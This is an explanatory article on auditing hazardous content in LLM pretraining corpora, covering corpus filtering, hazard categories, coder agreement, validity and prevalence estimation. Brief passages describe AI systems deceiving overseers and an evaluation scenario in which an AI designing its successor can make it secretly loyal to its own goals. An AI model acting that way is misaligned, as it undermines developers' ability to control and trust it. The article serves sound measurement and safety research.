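# Measuring Hazardous Content in Pretraining Corpora, and Whether It Predicts Model Behavior

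## What is counted, and what the count is supposed to predict

A large language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal parameters until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of this text usually comes from the open web, so the model learns from encyclopedia articles, patents and recipes, but also from abuse, pornography, technical writing that could help somebody build a weapon, and stories in which computers turn on their owners. Researchers try to estimate how much of this hazardous material a corpus contains, partly because they hope the estimate will help them predict how the finished model behaves.

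### How a web crawl becomes a corpus

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own web crawlers. Many other corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

Little of that reaches a model. Corpus builders strip the menus and code from each page and keep the running text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) defines a document as the text from a single web address and reports how much cleaning removed from C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 snapshot. The English pages of that snapshot came to 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. The builders removed lines without closing punctuation, documents of fewer than five sentences, placeholder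 text, and any document containing a word from a public list of obscenities. That left 365 million documents (a third of the original number) and 156 billion tokens (a ninth).

Later corpora are far bigger. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) drew on 96 snapshots. They blocked adult sites by web address, kept pages that a language classifier scored as English, and applied rules against repetitive or garbled text. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the multilingual sequel, reports that about 40 percent of documents pass the English filter. These steps left roughly 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced the total to 20 trillion, and further rules, some borrowed from C4, reduced it to 15 trillion. For DCLM, described in *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) began with everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023, a pool of 200 billion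 documents and 240 trillion tokens. After applying the usual rules and deduplication, they kept only the top tenth of documents as ranked by a small classifier they had trained to favor text resembling answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. The finished corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2 percent of the pool.

Most of these steps are meant to improve quality, and only a few (C4's obscenity list, FineWeb's blocked addresses) target anything like hazard. But every step changes how much hazardous text is left, sometimes in unintended ways. For example, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots, because removing those too produced worse models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear dozens of times in the deduplicated text. Because each corpus is processed differently, estimates of hazardous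 content do not carry over from raw Common Crawl to C4, or from C4 to DCLM.

### What post-training adds

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text, so if a user types a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Post-training is the later stage that turns it into an assistant. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion, a stage called midtraining or annealing, consisted of longer and better text. They then trained the models on 2.15 million sample conversations, about 150,000 of which concerned safety, and on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, less than one percent of what the models had already seen.

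Much of the interest in counting toxic text comes from doubt that pretraining leaves a model's behavior neutral, a doubt Tice and colleagues share. On the usual view, a model learns language and facts in pretraining, then learns how to behave, including refusing certain requests, in post-training. If that view were complete, hazardous text in the corpus would affect what a model knows but have little effect on how it acts.

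### Three kinds of hazardous content

A guide for parents on preventing suicide and a page that glorifies self-harm and urges readers to try it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, but differ in intent. A keyword search may well rank the guide as the worse of the two, since it uses the clinical terms more often. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) object on these grounds to tools that sort text only into safe and toxic, and they add a third label, topical. Toxic content, in this sense, is text that abuses, degrades or promotes harm. Topical content is text about a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as news, medicine or research.

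The writer's intent is much less useful for identifying hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that could help someone cause serious harm. A virology paper may come from people who want better vaccines and still contain a step that a weapon maker needs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell biology that could be used in weapons from ordinary biology, so that they could remove the former from a corpus. This task did not require judging whether the writer meant well. By the standard applied to the two self-harm pages, nearly all the text they wanted to remove would count as topical.

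Another category is text that depicts misconduct by AI systems. Tice and colleagues include both fiction about rogue machines and technical literature in which safety researchers describe models that deceive their overseers. The worry is that a model trained on such descriptions, and later told that it is an AI assistant, will act as the AIs in its training text do, so safety research could be as hazardous as fiction. Such text is also hard to identify with a list of words. The list that Tice and colleagues used matched general discussion of AI as well as hostile mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. That figure measures how much text about AI the list found, an unknown part of which depicts misconduct.

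A single percentage for "harmful content" that does not specify which of these it covers is close to uninterpretable.

### Shares and counts

Prevalence is the true share of documents, or of tokens, that are hazardous under a stated definition. Researchers can't observe it directly. They observe the flagged share, which is the share that a particular instrument marks as hazardous, and which changes with the instrument even if the corpus stays the same. For example, O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list that flagged 9.36 percent of the documents in their midtraining data. After a trained classifier reviewed those documents for the same hazardous content, 4.96 percent of all documents remained flagged. Neither number is the prevalence, and both are probably well above it, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much.

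The choice of unit, documents or tokens, also changes the result. Dodge and colleagues' figures for C4 with and without its obscenity list imply that the list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6 percent) and 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 percent). The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word.

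An occurrence count is the absolute number of hazardous documents or mentions in a corpus, whatever the corpus's size. It can rise while the hazardous share falls. Suppose an old corpus has 1 million documents, of which 20,000 (2 percent) are hazardous. Its successor starts from a crawl of 10 million documents, also 2 percent hazardous, and a filter removes 160,000 of the 200,000 hazardous documents and nothing else. The new corpus has 40,000 hazardous documents among 9.84 million, or about 0.4 percent. Prevalence has fallen to about a fifth of what it was, but training on the whole corpus now includes twice as many hazardous documents. Real corpora have grown by more than this. DCLM has roughly 24 times as many tokens as C4 (the ratio is inexact because the two counts use different tokenizers), so the share would have to fall about 24-fold to keep the count constant.

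Whether the count or the share should matter more depends on how models learn. The count is the better guide if a model learns a fact after it appears in the training data some number of times, while the share is better if the model absorbs something like the average tone of that data.

### Judging the instrument

To check how reliable a flagged share is, researchers have people label the hazardous documents in a sample and compare those labels with the instrument's output. Each document falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented and assume 10,000 documents, 200 of them hazardous.

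| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 490 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 9,310 |

Precision is the fraction of flagged documents that are hazardous (160 of 650, or about 25 percent). Recall is the fraction of hazardous documents that are flagged (160 of 200, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless documents that are flagged (490 of 9,800, or 5 percent). People often confuse this rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 75 percent here. The instrument flags 6.5 percent of all documents, more than three times the prevalence of 2 percent, even though its recall and false-positive rate both look respectable. Filling in the table also requires labeling each document as hazardous or harmless, and two careful readers may disagree about a page that both reports and half-endorses a conspiracy theory.

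### What a count might predict

"Behavior" covers at least three outcomes, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

A dangerous capability is something a model could do to contribute to serious harm if it tried, even if it never does. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Testers therefore want to measure what a model can do even if it would normally refuse, and base models are convenient for this because they have not been trained to refuse. The standard public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security to be close to dangerous knowledge without revealing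 it. The published version has 3,668 questions. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not show that it could combine what it knows to help one.

A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and tests for it leave the model a choice. Mendu and colleagues cut 10,376 snippets from web pages, gave the opening of each to six base models, and used an automated classifier to check whether the continuation turned toxic. Tice and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to generate 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, from texts on AI safety. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Because models are sensitive to details such as the order of the answers, they posed each question in eight formats that varied this order and other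 features. *PropensityBench* (2025) is less like a questionnaire. It gives models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, and it found that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to how safely it behaves.

A refusal failure is a case in which a model complies with a request that its developer meant it to refuse. To measure these failures, evaluators send a model a set of such requests, some plain and some disguised to get past its training, and record how often it complies. Compliance is a kind of propensity, but it deserves separate treatment because it depends so heavily on post-training and on what the developer has decided to forbid. A base model cannot fail in this sense because it never learned to refuse. A failure also does not imply a capability, since a model can agree to help and then produce nonsense. Similar refusal rates may also hide large differences in other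 behavior. *VirtualCrime* (2026) describes a simulation in which models acted as criminals and then faced questioning. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude both refused at high rates under the tougher questioning, though they had differed widely in their propensity for excessive harm during the simulation.

None of these tests is a gold standard for checking a corpus count. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls for assessing both capabilities and propensities, and says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior. A weak correlation between count and outcome may therefore mean that the corpus does not matter, or only that the tests measure the outcome badly.

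Counts of hazardous content may predict some outcomes better than others. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, whereas a model can be toxic or compliant without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, a count of hazardous biology papers could predict capability better than a count of abusive pages predicts abuse.

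Whether a published count is accurate and whether an accurate count would predict model behavior are separate questions. An instrument that overcounts threefold in every corpus still ranks the corpora correctly, so its numbers might predict which model will turn out worse. An exact count of hazardous documents could predict nothing if post-training overrides whatever the model learned from them, or if a few hundred documents have as much effect as a million.

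## What content analysis requires of a measurement

Social scientists were sorting and counting texts long before language models existed. They call this method content analysis, and they have written a good deal about when to trust the counts. Klaus Krippendorff, whose textbook *Content Analysis* is a standard reference, describes the goal as "replicable and valid inferences from texts". A count is replicable if other people who follow the same instructions get the same number, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures.

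Nakamura, Tan and Yean explain in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) that these two aims are in tension. Counting a keyword is perfectly replicable, but the keyword may have little to do with the concept. A thoughtful reader who judges each page as a whole gets closer to the concept, but another may well disagree.

In a corpus audit, software does nearly all the labeling because nobody can read 365 million documents. But people usually label the sample used to train or check the software, and their mistakes carry over to the whole corpus. *Text as Data* (2013), an influential review by the political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart, described automated methods as useful but wrong models of language that would never replace careful reading. On that view, researchers should check software against human labels, which only helps if those labels are good.

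### From pages to labels

Auditors start by choosing a unit, usually the page, the passage or the token. In a forum thread of 6,000 tokens, for example, one reply of 60 tokens might urge another user to self-harm. Coders who label whole pages would count all 6,000 tokens as hazardous, while coders who label passages would count only the 60 tokens in the reply, or 1 percent of the thread. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting shares are not comparable.

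Smaller units locate the hazard more precisely, but coders must then agree on where a passage lies as well as what to call it. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, illustrates how coders can agree on a passage's label and length but not on its location. Small units also remove context. A threat reads the same quoted in a court report as on the page of the person who made it, so auditors need to decide how much of the surrounding text a coder may consult.

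Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, ask for a sample of units that are independent of one another and drawn at random, or nearly so, from the material being studied. Independence is difficult to achieve with web corpora because duplicates survive cleaning and pages from the same site often share authors and templates. A sample of 1,000 pages that includes 200 from a single forum gives an auditor less information than 1,000 independent pages would.

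The codebook is the written set of definitions and rules that coders apply. It is most useful for hard cases, such as a novel with an abusive narrator, a news story that quotes a slur, or a page that condemns a poison and then explains how to make it. Without rules for these cases, each coder will decide them individually.

Manuals such as Kimberly Neuendorf's *The Content Analysis Guidebook* recommend training coders, having them practice, and letting them talk through their disagreements. Krippendorff warns that thorough but undocumented training, discussion of how to read the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus all raise agreement without making the data more replicable, because the coders come to share an understanding that nobody has written down. The two positions are compatible if the discussion happens during a pilot, the results go into the codebook, and the coders then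 work alone on new pages.

Krippendorff also wants coders to be replaceable, meaning that others with similar qualifications could do the job. An audit of hazardous biology could meet this condition with virologists as coders, provided that any competent virologist could apply the labels. It would fail if only the people who built the classifier could apply them.

### Measuring agreement

Krippendorff distinguishes stability (the same coder gives the same label twice), replicability (different coders give the same label) and accuracy (the labels match a trusted standard). Accuracy is the strongest evidence, but a trusted standard rarely exists, so content analysts mostly test replicability.

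The percentage of pages on which two coders agree is a badly misleading measure of reliability when the category is rare. Artstein, a computational linguist, gives the example of a 19,000-token text in which about 200 tokens belong to the category. Two coders who each marked 200 tokens, with none in common, would still agree on 98 percent of the tokens.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that coders show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

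α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the labels have no relation to the pages. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the procedure for two coders and two labels. Suppose the coders read 100 pages. They both mark the same 4 as hazardous and the same 90 as safe, and they disagree on the remaining 6, so they agree on 94 percent of the pages.

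1. Observed disagreement is 6 pages in 100, or 0.06.
2. The coders have assigned 200 labels between them. Of these, 14 are "hazardous" (two for each of the 4 agreed pages and one for each of the 6 split pages) and 186 are "safe".
3. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from these 200 differ, which is 2 × 14 × 186 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.131.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.131, or about 0.54.

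Alpha is low here because "safe" is so common a label. Coders who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions, would agree on about 87 percent of pages. If hazardous and safe pages were equally common (47 of each, with the same 6 splits), expected disagreement would be about 0.50 and alpha would be 0.88. The same formula gives an alpha just below zero for Artstein's two annotators.

The low figure reflects real disagreement, even though the coders agreed on 94 percent of the pages. They agreed on only 4 of the 10 pages that at least one of them marked as hazardous. Those 10 pages matter most for measuring how much hazardous text a corpus holds.

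Krippendorff's usual thresholds are 0.80 for reliable data and 0.67 for data that support tentative conclusions, and anything lower counts as unreliable. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data* (2026) applies these thresholds to 46 models. The coders in the example score below both thresholds, while the 0.77 that Mendu and colleagues report is in the tentative range.

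Alpha is also unstable when so few pages are hazardous. If the coders had agreed that just one of the six split pages was hazardous, alpha would have been 0.64. Hayes and Krippendorff therefore recommend a confidence interval, which they obtain by recomputing alpha on thousands of random resamples of the coders' paired judgments. In their example, five coders rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles and reached an alpha of 0.76, with a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value was below 0.80 was about 95 percent.

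Auditors often add suspicious pages to their sample so that coders see enough hazardous ones, but alpha from an enriched sample doesn't describe the corpus, because blatant cases will tend to raise it and borderline cases to lower it. Alpha also doesn't depend on which coder gave which label. In the worked example, it is 0.54 whether each coder marked three of the six split pages as hazardous (so that both report a hazardous share of 7 percent) or one coder marked all six (so that the shares are 10 and 4 percent). Auditors should therefore publish each coder's share alongside alpha.

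Better instructions can raise agreement between coders considerably. Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students in political science, labeled 100 texts for whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. With a thin codebook, they reached an alpha of about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases, and relabeled the same texts. Alpha rose to 0.64, which is still below the lower threshold, and some of the gain may come from having seen the texts before.

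### Whether the label means what it should

Perfect agreement does not make a label valid. Two coders told to mark every page containing the word "anthrax" would reach an alpha of 1, but they would also mark harmless pages, such as cattle-farming advice and reviews of the metal band Anthrax.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought social scientists' account of validity to computer science. It is about constructs, which are abstractions such as teacher effectiveness that researchers must infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. Two of these, face validity and predictive validity, differ enough from the rest to discuss separately.

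Face validity means that the measurements look plausible. An auditor can read 50 flagged pages and judge whether a sensible person would call them hazardous. This takes an afternoon and catches gross failures, such as a list that mostly flags sex education. But the check is subjective, and reading only flagged pages does not reveal the hazardous pages that the instrument missed.

Construct validity mainly concerns whether an instrument captures the whole concept and little else. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American healthcare providers used to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. It predicted patients' future costs and treated those costs as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. A keyword list similarly uses vocabulary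 as a stand-in for harm, and it fails when the two don't match, as in a suicide-prevention guide, which may contain the listed words but isn't harmful.

One check is whether the instrument agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement can be falsely reassuring when the measures share a flaw. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier reviewed only documents that their keyword list had already flagged, so agreement between the two is no evidence about hazardous documents the list missed. Another check is whether scores correlate with something they shouldn't. C4's obscenity list disproportionately removed long documents, so it seems to partly measure length.

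Predictive validity means that the measurements predict a separately measured outcome, here the behavior of a model trained on the corpus. Jacobs and Wallach add that the outcome must not already be part of the measure. This condition is easy to break. Suppose a researcher uses one classifier to score both the pretraining text and the model's output, and the classifier mistakes friendly swearing for abuse. A corpus full of swearing will score high, and so will a model that has learned to swear. The correlation between the scores would be real, but it would show a link between swearing in the corpus and swearing in the output, rather than between abuse in each.

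Predictive validity is more about whether a measure is useful than about what it means, so a count can have predictive validity without measuring hazard. For example, a word list that in practice measures the share of forum posts might still predict which models will be rude.

### Why "dangerous biology" is hard to define

Jacobs and Wallach call a construct essentially contested when people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. Their main example is fairness, and "hazardous" is probably another. The difficulty goes beyond vague wording. Nakamura and colleagues cite Krippendorff's view that texts have no qualities independent of their readers, and technical text is a good example.

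The risk a page carries depends on who reads it, so a coder must label it with a particular reader in mind. A page that describes how to keep a virus stable outside the body is useless to someone without laboratory training, and an experienced virologist may already know what it says. It could matter a great deal to a graduate student with some skill and bad intentions.

Intent complicates matters further. The writer's is little help with technical text, and the reader's isn't on the page.

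The label also depends on what else is public. A page describing a procedure adds almost nothing if every textbook describes it too, but adds a lot if the only other description is in an obscure thesis. An unchanged page can therefore become less hazardous over time as others repeat its contents. Similarly, removing one description of a procedure from a corpus will do little if a thousand others remain.

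Measurement is still possible. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which understanding of a contested construct they have chosen. Researchers could specify in their codebook a reader with an undergraduate degree in biology, and count only information that standard textbooks lacked on a given date. Another team could reasonably choose a different reader and get a count several times larger. The teams would then disagree about which risks matter, and more labeling would not resolve that disagreement.

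### Language models as coders

In *Three gaps in computational text analysis methods for social sciences*, Baden, Pipal and colleagues (2021) argue that developers of text-analysis tools have put technology ahead of validity and paid little attention to how a concept becomes a measurement. They also find that the tools focus too narrowly on specific contents and document-level patterns, and that English-language tools dominate. All three criticisms apply to corpus audits. For example, an English-only tool misses most of the crawl behind FineWeb.

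Language models may help with the narrowness, since they can apply a written codebook directly instead of matching words. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on labeling tasks from 14 political science studies. For each study, the three researchers and 13 models labeled the same 100 texts with the same codebook. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most with each other, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha averaged 0.28, and those same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. A separate group of 165 paid online workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

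This supports the claim that models can code about as well as attentive people, but the people did not do very well. By Krippendorff's thresholds, only one of the 14 tasks had reliable human labels, and 11 had an alpha below 0.67. The four tasks with the rarest categories resembled the worked example, with raw agreement above 85 percent but alpha below 0.45. The coders had no training, so a professional team would probably have done better. Newer models may well follow complicated codebooks more faithfully, but no model can agree closely with all three coders when the coders disagree with one another.

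Other evidence is less favorable. In *Credibility Matters*, a 2026 study of cryptocurrency influencers, two human coders labeled 120 interview segments. Their alpha was 0.78 with each other, but only 0.55 and 0.59 with coding done with a language model's help. The study is small and on an unrelated subject, but it shows that good agreement between people doesn't guarantee good agreement with a model.

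A model that gives the same answer every time is stable in Krippendorff's sense, but its answer may still be wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, classes random errors as problems of reliability and systematic errors as problems of validity. Running the same prompt ten times tests only for random errors.

Models and people tend to struggle with the same texts, which is perhaps the most useful result for auditors. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the humans. They suggest using disagreement among models to find ambiguous texts, then reporting the share as a range, from its value if every ambiguous text is a negative case to its value if every one is a positive case. If the six split pages in the worked example are the ambiguous ones, the hazardous share lies between 4 and 10 percent.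 That range is uncomfortably wide for a rare category, but reporting a single figure would hide uncertainty about what belongs in the category.

### Comparing corpora with a flawed instrument

A practical auditor might reply that much of this doesn't matter. Developers often want to know which of two corpora is worse, and they can find out with an imperfect measure if it is equally error-prone on both.

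The reply is sound when the instrument has the same recall and false-positive rate in both corpora, and its recall is higher than its false-positive rate. The flagged share then rises with prevalence, so the ranking is right. The size of the measured gap may still be wrong. The instrument in the earlier table flagged 6.5 percent of a corpus with a prevalence of 2 percent, and it would still flag 5.75 percent of a corpus with a prevalence of 1 percent.

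If error rates differ between corpora, the flagged share can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one corpus has a prevalence of 1 percent but contains a lot of medicine and news, which raises its false-positive rate to 5 percent. Another has a prevalence of 2 percent but little such text, and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. With recall at 80 percent in both, the flagged share is about 5.8 percent in the first corpus and 3.6 percent in the second, although hazardous content is twice as prevalent in the second.

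Jacobs and Wallach give a more everyday example. Men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, but men do so more often and by more. Someone using these profiles to compare the sexes would correctly conclude that men are taller but would overestimate the difference.

Equal error rates are plausible for two random samples from the same crawl, or for neighboring snapshots processed identically. They are much less plausible across languages, or between a raw crawl and a corpus whose builders selected for explanatory prose. The comparison is invalid when the builders have already filtered a corpus with the same instrument used to measure it. A search of C4 for the words on the obscenity list used to filter it should find almost none, however much abuse remains that uses different words. Companies also update and retire hosted language models, so last year's prompt may no longer be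 the same instrument.

### A checklist for corpus audits

Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023), who developed a validation framework called ValiTex, describe existing guidance on validating text-based measures as fragmented. For hazardous content in a pretraining corpus, auditors should be able to provide at least the following:

1. The kind of hazard they counted, and for technical knowledge, the reader they had in mind and what they treated as already public.
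2. The unit they labeled, with results in both documents and tokens.
3. The exact version of the corpus, how they drew the sample, and how they handled duplicates.
4. The full codebook, word list or prompt, including the version of any model that applied it.
5. The coders' qualifications and training, and confirmation that they worked independently on pages they had not discussed.
6. Alpha for the hazardous label with a confidence interval, the underlying counts of agreement and disagreement, and each coder's own hazardous share.
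7. Precision and recall, based on a labeled sample that includes unflagged pages, and whether they corrected the published share for misclassification.
8. For any comparison between corpora, error rates measured separately in each.
9. For any claim about model behavior, an outcome that they scored with a different instrument from the one they used on the corpus.

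## The arithmetic of estimating rare content

A classifier can correctly label 99.9 percent of the pages in a corpus and still overstate the amount of hazardous text a hundredfold. This happens when harmless pages outnumber hazardous ones so heavily that even a very low false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true positives.

### From the flagged share back to prevalence

Let p be the prevalence. The classifier flags some hazardous pages, which make up a share p of the corpus, and some harmless ones, which make up the remaining 1 − p. Adding the two gives

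flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

For the instrument in the earlier table, with a prevalence of 2 percent, a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, this is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5 percent. An auditor knows the flagged share and wants p, so the useful version is

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

which turns the 6.5 percent back into 0.015 ÷ 0.75, or 2 percent.

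Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the estimator requires. Recall and the false-positive rate must differ, since otherwise the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. The error rates must also be the same in the population of interest as in the data used to measure them. This second condition is easy to break with web text, because auditors like to test a classifier on difficult harmless pages, such as medical advice and crime reporting. The false-positive rate will be higher on those pages than on a whole crawl, so an auditor who uses that rate will subtract too much.

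Subtracting too many false positives can produce a negative prevalence estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share falls below the false-positive rate of 3.2 percent. Such a zero means only that real cases can't be distinguished from false positives in the data. When recall is low, a judge may flag nothing, and no correction can recover the true share from that result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge with a recall of roughly 20 percent that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations.

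The error rates are also estimates, and their uncertainty adds to the uncertainty of the corrected figure. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

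Correction matters much less for common categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier found security vulnerabilities in 26.1 percent of a collection of add-ons for AI agents. Correcting for a recall of 82.5 percent and a false-positive rate of 5.8 percent raised this only to 26.5 percent, because the misses and false alarms nearly canceled out. If only 1 add-on in 1,000 had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 5.9 percent of the collection.

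### One page in 100,000

Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is hazardous, and a classifier has a recall of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which would be excellent for web text. In 10 million pages, it flags 99 of the 100 hazardous pages and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. It therefore flags 0.101 percent of all pages, about a hundred times the true prevalence, and just under 1 percent of the flagged pages are hazardous.

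The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the right answer here only if the auditor knows the false-positive rate almost exactly. An auditor who believes it is 0.09 percent will get a prevalence eleven times too high, and one who believes it is 0.11 percent will get a negative number. To estimate that rate with a standard error no larger than the prevalence, the auditor would need to label about 10 million harmless pages. An auditor who could label that many pages wouldn't need the classifier, because 10 million random pages would contain about 100 hazardous ones, enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 20 percent.

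False positives also distort comparisons between corpora. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that when two populations have the same error rates, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate. That factor is 0.989 here, so the absolute difference is nearly unchanged, but the ratio shrinks almost to one. A second corpus with twice the prevalence would have a flagged share of 0.102 percent instead of 0.101 percent, and a tiny difference between the two corpora's false-positive rates could hide or reverse that gap.

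Having experts read a sample of the flagged pages to estimate precision takes much less work than measuring the classifier's false-positive rate. The flagged share times precision equals prevalence times recall, since both are the share of all pages that are hazardous and flagged. An auditor who knows the precision can therefore estimate how many hazardous pages the classifier found. This number is a lower bound on the total number of hazardous pages. To estimate the total, the auditor also needs to know recall, the share of hazardous pages that the classifier flags.

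### Why recall is the hard part

Precision concerns flagged pages, which are few enough to sample well. Recall depends on hazardous pages hidden among hundreds of millions of unflagged ones.

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged documents and finds nothing hazardous. If a share m of the unflagged documents were hazardous, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)^3000, which drops to 5 percent when m is about 0.1 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 0.1 percent are hazardous. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of documents read. In a corpus of 410 million documents, it allows for up to 410,000 missed hazardous ones.

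If this corpus has the prevalence from the last example, it contains 4,100 hazardous documents, of which the classifier finds 4,059 and misses 41. The 3,000 clean pages are consistent with 41 misses, but also with 410,000, which would mean a recall of 1 percent. Even to show that recall is at least about 50 percent, the auditor would have to read 300,000 unflagged pages and find nothing hazardous.

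Reviewers who search large document collections, for example for evidence in a lawsuit, face the same difficulty. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes rules that have reviewers label a random sample, use it to estimate recall (the share of relevant documents their search has found), and stop once the estimate is high enough. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points can take a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1 page in 100,000 is relevant, a random sample would need about 38.5 million pages to include that many.

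Auditors can do better by using the classifier's score, the number that determines whether a document is flagged. Suppose they set apart the 4.1 million unflagged documents with scores closest to the flagging threshold (1 percent of the corpus). If they read 3,000 documents from this band and find nothing, the bound for the band is 0.1 percent of 4.1 million, or 4,100 documents.

This doesn't yet help with the other 406 million. Reading another 3,000 pages there would give a bound of about 406,000, hardly better than before. But the auditors can also score 300 pages that experts know to be hazardous and that they collected without the classifier's help. If all 300 land in the upper band or above the threshold, at most about 1 percent of such pages should score lower. The flagged documents and the upper band together hold at most about 8,200 hazardous documents, so the lower band would hold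 at most about 80. The bound on missed documents falls from 410,000 to about 4,200. (Each of the two bounds has 95 percent confidence, so the combination has at least 90.)

The argument depends on the 300 known pages resembling the hazardous pages in the corpus. That is doubtful, because experts are less likely to have collected unusual pages, such as those in slang or another language, and a classifier is most likely to miss those pages.

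### Estimating the share without trusting each label

Computer scientists use the term quantification for estimating a category's share rather than classifying each item correctly. *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) traces the idea back to at least 1966 and the name to George Forman, who needed to track the changing mix of customer-support problems at HP. The obvious method, classify and count, reports the share of items that the classifier flags. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that this estimate is usually biased. Forman's adjusted count corrects it with the Rogan-Gladen formula. He also developed variants that change the classifier's threshold. One of them, median sweep, applies the correction at many thresholds and takes the median result, so a badly estimated error rate at one threshold has less effect on the estimate.

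Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, estimate a category's share of a collection without classifying individual documents. They use how often words occur in labeled documents and in the whole collection. As a simplified example, suppose one word appears in 30 percent of the pages that experts labeled hazardous, 2 percent of those they labeled harmless, and 3.4 percent of the corpus. If p is the hazardous share of the corpus, then 0.034 = 0.30p + 0.02(1 − p), so p is 5 percent. The real method uses many combinations of words and finds the shares that best reproduce their frequencies in the whole collection.

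The labeled pages need to use the same language as the corpus, but they don't need to have the same prevalence, which is useful when experts have deliberately collected hazardous examples. *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (Jerzak, King and Strezhnev, 2023) improves the method and reports that it can perform poorly when the meaning of words changes between the two sets, or when the categories use language that is too similar. The second weakness is serious when separating toxic pages from topical ones, because they often share a vocabulary.

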